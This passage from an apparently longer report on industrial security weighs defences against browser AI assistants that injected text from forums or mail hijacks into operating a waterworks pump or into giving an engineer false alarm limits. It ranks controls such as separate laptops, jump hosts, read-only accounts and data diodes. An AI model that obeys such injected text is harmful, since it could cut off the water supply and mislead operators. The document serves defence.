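Such a rule also wouldn't make the assistant ask before operating the pump. To do so, it would have to cover a site's own buttons too, at least those whose effects can't be undone. In Iqbal's data, that would raise the share of steps needing approval from 10% to 56%. A better rule would require approval only for the few buttons that move machinery. A browser maker can't easily tell which buttons those are, but the utility knows which of its pages are control interfaces.

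## Defences in the plant

A utility knows which of its web pages control machinery, and it decides what its laptops, accounts and network connections allow. It can therefore protect the pump without making any AI model better at recognising attacks. Governments have published advice on using AI in plants and on remote access to plants, but none of it deals directly with browser assistants.

### Government advice on AI in plants

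In December 2025 CISA and eight partner agencies, in seven countries altogether, issued four voluntary principles for using AI in OT:

1. Understand AI. Plants should learn its particular risks, including prompt injection, and train staff to check its output against other evidence, such as a second sensor or a voltage reading.
2. Consider AI use in the OT domain. Plants should ask whether an established technology would do the job, protect their data, and find out from equipment vendors what AI their products contain.
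3. Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks. Someone has to be responsible for the AI, and staff should test it away from the live process first.
4. Embed oversight and failsafe practices. People should take part in critical decisions, and the plant should keep running safely when the AI fails.

NSA (2025), one of the partners, states the second principle more bluntly in its press release, advising plants to integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

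The agencies place language models mainly on the business networks and expect plants to use simpler predictive models at levels 0 to 3, for example to spot equipment that is wearing out. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because the models can invent plausible but false information.

The agencies tell plants to avoid sharing sensitive data with models that an outside company hosts. Network and logic diagrams are among the data they most want plants to protect. Most browser assistants send what they read to an outside company, so an engineer who asks one about a network diagram goes against this advice. The agencies also warn that a momentary value, such as a pressure reading, can last much longer if someone trains a model on it. If an AI system needs plant data, they prefer that the plant send the data out to it, so that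 the system never has a standing connection into the plant.

They advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. If the AI fails, the process should fall back to ordinary automation or manual control. At the waterworks, the PLC would keep filling the tank by itself.

### An assistant that arrives with a browser update

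It is debatable whether these principles cover the assistant on the engineer's laptop. The agencies define an AI-enabled OT system as any OT system or network with at least one AI component "within the overall system". The laptop is on the business network, but it can operate the pump through the remote-access portal. If that makes the laptop part of the overall system, the waterworks' OT became AI-enabled when an update added the assistant to the browser.

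Most of the document supports a narrower reading. The main text never mentions browsers, and nearly every procedure in it begins with a decision to adopt AI. The operator writes a business case, chooses a supplier, runs tests and then connects the system. The worked example is a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The agencies tell plants to demand that OT vendors give them control over AI features, but a browser maker isn't an OT vendor, and a small utility has little influence over what Google puts in Chrome.

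In practice, the guidance doesn't cover this case, because a manager could follow all four principles for the plant's own equipment and still have an assistant running next to the pump page.

Much of the advice would help if the manager applied it to the laptop anyway, but some of it doesn't fit. For example, the agencies want logs to identify the AI separately from any user. A browser assistant works inside the engineer's session, so the log on the pump's controller would attribute the assistant's actions to the engineer.

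### Zero trust for plants

Advice about remote access is more useful here because it works even if no one has noticed the AI. In April 2026, CISA released *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, a guide written with the FBI and the US departments of War, Energy and State. Under zero trust, designers don't trust a user or device just because it is inside the network, and they assume that an intruder has already got in. The guide does not mention AI or browsers.

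Some of its advice would still limit a hijacked assistant. CISA advises plants to keep the login systems for the office and the plant completely separate. If the waterworks portal accepts the engineer's office login, an assistant that can open new tabs could enter the portal even if the engineer hadn't opened it that day. If the portal has its own password and requires a code from the engineer's phone, the assistant can use only a session that the engineer has already started.

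The guide also recommends a type of monitoring that doesn't depend on who is logged in. In specification-based detection, staff define how the process should behave and the system raises an alert when it behaves differently. Suppose the waterworks pump normally restarts when the tank falls to 85%. A rule could raise an alert whenever the pump is off and the tank is below 80%. With a full tank of 600 cubic metres and a demand of 100 cubic metres an hour, the alert would come after

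(0.20 × 600) / 100 = 1.2 hours

and leave 4.8 hours to restart the pump. The rule would work equally well against an assistant, a thief with a password or a blown fuse, as long as nobody could change it from the pump page.

### Keeping the assistant away from the pump page

The controls below are listed from strongest to weakest, assuming that the on-call engineer must still be able to stop the pump from home. If the waterworks could give up remote control, a one-way data link would rank near the top.

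**No general browser on control machines.** The SCADA server, the operator screens and the engineering workstation don't need a browser that can open any website. Without one, forum posts and webmail can't reach a browser assistant there. Plants can't always remove browsers, because many operator screens are web pages, but these screens need only a locked browser that opens a fixed list of plant pages. Staff lose little, since they can read manuals on another computer. This control doesn't protect the engineer's office laptop, where an assistant is most likely to open a pump page.

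**The engineer uses separate laptops for email and control.** The control laptop has no assistant and opens only the portal, not email or forums. The portal accepts connections only from this laptop, so a hijacked assistant on the office laptop cannot reach the pump.

The engineer has to carry two computers while on call, and the utility has to buy and update them. A cheaper option is two browsers on one laptop, with the assistant only in the one used for mail. This is weaker because Zenity's researchers got assistants to run commands on the computer itself, and such commands might reach the other browser. Neither option stops the engineer from reading a false pressure limit on one screen and typing it into the other.

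Companies can enforce browser settings on the computers they manage, so the waterworks could turn off the built-in assistant and block extensions such as ChatGPT's and Claude's. The engineer would lose the assistants' summaries and form filling but could keep using a single laptop.

Gemini in Chrome is on by default for Workspace organisations, though they can disable it. In Edge, according to Microsoft's *New in Edge for Business* (2026), administrators have to enable the acting assistant by policy, and it is subject to data loss prevention, software that tries to stop sensitive information from leaving a company. This could help with a leaked network drawing, but not with a click on "Stop" on the pump page, which sends no sensitive information anywhere.

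A policy applies only to computers the utility manages. An engineer could log in to the portal from a home computer with any assistant installed, so the portal also has to refuse unmanaged computers.

### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

The technology research and advisory firm Gartner recommended a much broader ban in late 2025. Its report, *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, told security chiefs to block all AI browsers for the foreseeable future. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists its reasons, which include prompt injection, mistaken actions, stolen credentials and the loss of company data to AI providers. Gartner's analysts added that organisations with a low tolerance for risk may need to keep the ban for longer. These presumably include water utilities, at least for the computers that can reach their pumps.

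The analysts expected understanding the risks to take "years, not months", and Gartner doesn't appear to have revised the advice since. Two of the three analysts later co-wrote a February 2026 guide to secure enterprise browsers, which a company's administrators control closely. Palo Alto Networks (2026), which sells such a browser, quotes the guide's prediction that 30% of enterprises will use this technology by 2029 to improve their control of browser extensions. This may suggest that Gartner sees managed browsers as the longer-term answer, but it doesn't withdraw the ban.

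The advice has become almost impossible to follow literally. Gartner defined an AI browser as one that has an AI sidebar and can carry out tasks on websites by itself. Thurrott's *Gartner* pointed out at the time that Microsoft Edge already met this definition and that Google was adding the same features to Chrome, which now has both. A utility that banned every such browser would have to remove the two its staff are most likely to use.

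Banning products by name doesn't work well. Coverage of Gartner's advice named Atlas and Comet as examples, but OpenAI has since retired Atlas and offers similar functions through a Chrome extension. A utility that had blocked only Atlas would now have a gap. The sensible way to apply the advice is to block AI features and extensions instead of particular browsers.

Critics object that bans drive staff towards unapproved tools, often called shadow IT. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls a blanket ban futile because the technology has already spread throughout companies. Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, which sells security training, told Infosecurity Magazine that such bans are rarely sustainable and that companies should assess the AI services behind each browser.

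In TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*, Randolph Barr, security chief at Cequence Security, says people try an AI browser at home, get used to it, and bring the habit to work through personal devices and browser settings that synchronise between computers. None of these critics gives figures on how many employees get around a ban, and several work for companies that sell alternatives to one.

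Malik's alternative also has problems. Will Tran of Spin.AI, another security company, told TechNewsWorld that AI vendors won't let customers audit their models, and a small waterworks would have even less chance of doing so than a bank.

Banning AI assistants can increase the risk to a plant's data while still reducing the risk to its process. Suppose a waterworks bans them, and an engineer instead photographs an alarm screen and asks a chatbot about it on a personal phone. The plant has lost some data, perhaps to a provider with weaker terms than the company's own. But the phone can't be used to stop the pump, provided that the control portal refuses personal devices. A utility could reduce both risks by allowing an approved assistant on the office laptop and forbidding assistants only on the device that opens the portal.

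### Finding the assistants and browsers

A utility can't disable an assistant it doesn't know about. CISA and its partners tell plants to keep an inventory of AI components, and the zero-trust guide calls a list of hardware and software the foundation for everything else. Leland (2026), in *Why the Browser is Becoming Security's Front Line*, warns that security teams already struggle to understand the tools they have and that shadow AI makes this harder. The problem is real, though Leland works for Island, a browser vendor, and the warning helps sell its product.

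An inventory normally lists programs, so it can miss an assistant that an update adds to a browser already on the list. The entry for the engineer's laptop might read "Google Chrome" both before and after Chrome gained the ability to click buttons. To detect the change, someone at the utility has to follow the browser makers' announcements and check which features each account has.

Plants handle changes to their own equipment much more carefully than updates to office browsers. CISA describes a formal process in which a board reviews the engineering, safety and operational aspects of each proposed change, and staff make a full backup before and after the change. Browser updates normally fall outside this process, even when they affect what can reach a pump in the plant.

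Plant equipment can also contain web browsers that are easy to overlook. In May 2026 Siemens disclosed a flaw in its SIMATIC HMI Unified Comfort Panels, which are touch screens for operating machines. If the plant hadn't set up protection for a panel's settings, anyone who could get into them could open a web browser through a help link without logging in.

CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, hosts a copy of CISA's notice about the flaw. The notice lists about 50 panel models, gives a severity of 7.7 out of 10 and attributes the flaw to an insecure default setting. Siemens fixed it in version 21 of the panel software. For plants that can't update yet, Siemens recommends disabling the taskbar and protecting the settings with access controls.

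The flaw was unrelated to AI, and neither notice mentions an assistant in the panel's browser. The severity score is based on an attacker with local access to the panel. The flaw is still relevant because an inventory that recorded only "operator panel" would have missed the browser. A manager could then have reported in good faith that the control room had no browsers that staff could open.

CISA warns that an ordinary active network scan can knock old equipment offline, so plants mostly identify devices by listening to their traffic. Automated tools may find only some of the devices in a network divided into many segments. For a small utility, walking round with a checklist and trying the help links may be more reliable.

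### Limiting what the session can do

The next controls leave the assistant in place and restrict what it can reach or change.

**Restricted remote access.** CISA strongly recommends sending all remote connections through a jump host on the boundary of the plant network. The jump host should require a second proof of identity, and it can record sessions and limit them to certain times. The waterworks engineer would log in to the jump host and open the pump page there instead of in the laptop's own browser.

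This helps less if the remote desktop appears inside a browser tab, as it does with some products. The tab then contains a picture of the pump page, and an assistant that works from screenshots could still find the "Stop" button and click it. The waterworks should therefore open the remote desktop in a separate program, or in a browser without an assistant.

Time limits reduce the risk further. If an engineer's browser is open for 40 hours a week and the engineer needs access to the pump for only two of them, closing the connection at other times removes 95% of the hours in which an assistant could use it. The benefit is probably smaller in practice, because engineers tend to ask for access when a pump has a fault, which is also when they search forums for a solution.

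Jump hosts have long been used against human intruders, but a jump host is useful only if its login is hard to steal. Most of the incidents Dragos responded to involved compromised credentials for a jump host or VPN.

An engineer who only needs to see the tank level can use a read-only account, which can't change anything. CISA notes that plants often intend remote access only for monitoring or emergencies, but can't enforce this without software that manages powerful accounts. Such software can temporarily grant permission to change values.

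The on-call engineer would keep a second login for stopping the pump. The guide treats emergency access as essential, so this login must not be so awkward that it delays someone in an emergency. But once the engineer logs in, an assistant in the same browser would also be able to stop the pump until the session ends.

Plants with newer controllers can set read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC, as CISA describes. The waterworks could let the engineer's account stop the pump but not change the low-level alarm. An assistant using that account could still stop the pump but could not delay the alarm, so the staff would keep their full 1.8 hours of warning. This would inconvenience the engineer very little, since few people need to change an alarm limit from home at night.

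Plants can switch off the web servers built into their PLCs, a precaution Siemens recommended long before browser assistants existed. *Cross-Site Scripting vulnerability in the SIMATIC S7-1200 CPU family* (2012) describes a flaw in that PLC's web server. If a user clicked on a malicious link, an attacker's script could run in the user's browser and send commands to the web server as that user. Siemens rated the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10 and released a firmware update to fix it. As workarounds, it told customers to disable JavaScript in the browser they used for the PLC, use a modern browser that filters such attacks, or deactivate the web server wherever possible.

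This is a good precedent because an equipment maker accepted that the safety of a PLC could depend on the settings of a user's browser. A manufacturer might issue a similar notice today, advising customers to disable AI assistants in any browser that opens a PLC page. The important difference is that Siemens had faulty software to repair in 2012, and the workarounds were for plants that hadn't installed the update. When a hijacked assistant presses "Stop", the PLC's web server is working correctly, so no firmware update will remove the problem.

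The three workarounds also differ in how well they would work against an AI assistant. A browser that filters out malicious scripts wouldn't stop an assistant, which can click an ordinary button without a malicious script. Disabling JavaScript wouldn't stop it either, unless the button needs JavaScript, in which case the engineer couldn't use the button. Switching off the web server would stop the assistant by removing the page. The S7-1200's server was off by default in 2012, so a plant that had never used it had nothing to switch off.

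Staff at the waterworks would have to go back to the vendor's own software or the SCADA screens for everything they now do on the pump page. If the SCADA software also has a web version, an assistant could use that instead, so the utility would need to check both.

**One-way data links.** A data diode is a device whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. The waterworks could use one to copy tank levels and pump readings to a dashboard on the office network, and no command could come back along the same path. A hijacked assistant could read the dashboard but couldn't control the pump, whatever permissions the engineer's account had.

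A diode would be the most reliable of the network controls if it were the only connection, because it doesn't depend on a setting that someone might change. But the engineer couldn't stop the pump from home either and would have to drive to the station or phone someone there. A diode therefore makes most sense for equipment that people need to watch from a distance but rarely operate that way. It also doesn't stop the assistant from sending the readings to its provider.

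### Switches and safety systems

A plant can also block a command after it arrives. If a pump has a local/remote switch on its cabinet, setting it to local makes the pump ignore commands from the network until someone at the station turns the switch back. Many PLCs also have a physical switch for choosing between normal running and programming, but it often doesn't help here. In the running position, a PLC may reject a new program but still accept an operator's command to stop a pump.

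With the pump's switch in the local position, an assistant couldn't start the pump while its inlet valve is closed, even if the engineer had asked it to get the pump running. The waterworks couldn't leave its only pump in local, because the PLC has to start and stop it automatically, but it could do so for a standby pump or during repairs. CISA mentions that plants often use physical access as a second proof of identity, and this switch follows a similar idea.

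Independent safety systems come last in the order because they limit the damage from an attack rather than prevent it. The zero-trust guide recommends separating them from the control system so that an intruder who reaches one can't disable the other. At the waterworks, a relief valve that opens at 6 bar would protect the pump even if the pump's alarm were set to 10 bar. It would do so even if a false summary had led an engineer to type in the bad limit, which none of the controls on remote access can prevent.

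However, such a valve can't keep the tank full. Most safety equipment treats a stopped pump as safe, so an attacker who wants only to interrupt the water supply may never trigger it. Safety systems can also fail if an attacker reaches them, as the Triton attack in Saudi Arabia showed.

### Controls against the five premises

A stranger's text can change how the pump runs only if all five premises hold: reach, permission, exposure, obedience and acceptance. The table shows which premise each control removes at the waterworks. "Other attacks only" means the control has faced real intruders, though it may not always have stopped them. "Proposed" means the evidence here includes no published test of the control, although agencies or vendors may recommend it and plants may have used it for years.

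| Control | Premise it removes | Cost in daily work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No general browser on control machines | Exposure, on those machines only | Staff read manuals on another computer | Proposed |
| Separate devices for mail and control | Reach, for the assistant on the office laptop | A second laptop to carry and update | Proposed |
| Assistants disabled by policy | Reach, on managed computers | No summaries or form filling | Proposed |
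| Jump host with time limits | Reach, outside approved hours | An extra login and a request before each job | Other attacks only |
| Read-only account | Permission | A second login to stop the pump | Proposed |
| PLC web server off | Reach, through the PLC's own page | Staff need the vendor's software or SCADA screens | Proposed |
| One-way data link | Reach, for every command | A trip to the station to stop the pump | Proposed |
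| Pump switched to local | Acceptance, for every remote command | A trip to switch it back, and no automatic running | Proposed |
| Independent safety system | Acceptance, for dangerous commands only | Regular inspection and testing | Other attacks only |

No control has the label "tested against assistants", because nobody appears to have published such a test. This is less worrying for a data diode, which has no return path and so blocks commands from any kind of software, than for a policy that disables assistants. The policy depends on the administrator finding every assistant and on the browser maker not adding a new one under a different setting. The laboratory could check most of the controls in the table by repeating the test that uses a spare PLC and an indicator lamp, with each control switched on in turn.

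None of the controls removes the assistant's obedience, which depends on the makers of the model and the browser. The plant can stop the attack without solving that problem by completely removing any one of the other premises.

The separate device is probably the best choice for the on-call engineer. It is the only one of the stronger controls that preserves remote operation without requiring the utility to track every new assistant. A utility that can't afford second laptops could disable assistants on the existing ones, make the portal refuse all other computers, and lock the alarm limits.

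People will sometimes break these rules, so a second control is still worthwhile. If staff follow the rule about separate devices nine times out of ten, an attack is roughly a tenth as likely to get through. A second control with the same record would reduce that to a hundredth if the lapses were independent, but they probably wouldn't be, because an engineer dealing with a burst main at three in the morning may well skip both. The permissions on the alarm limit and the relief valve would still work, since neither depends on the engineer remembering a rule.
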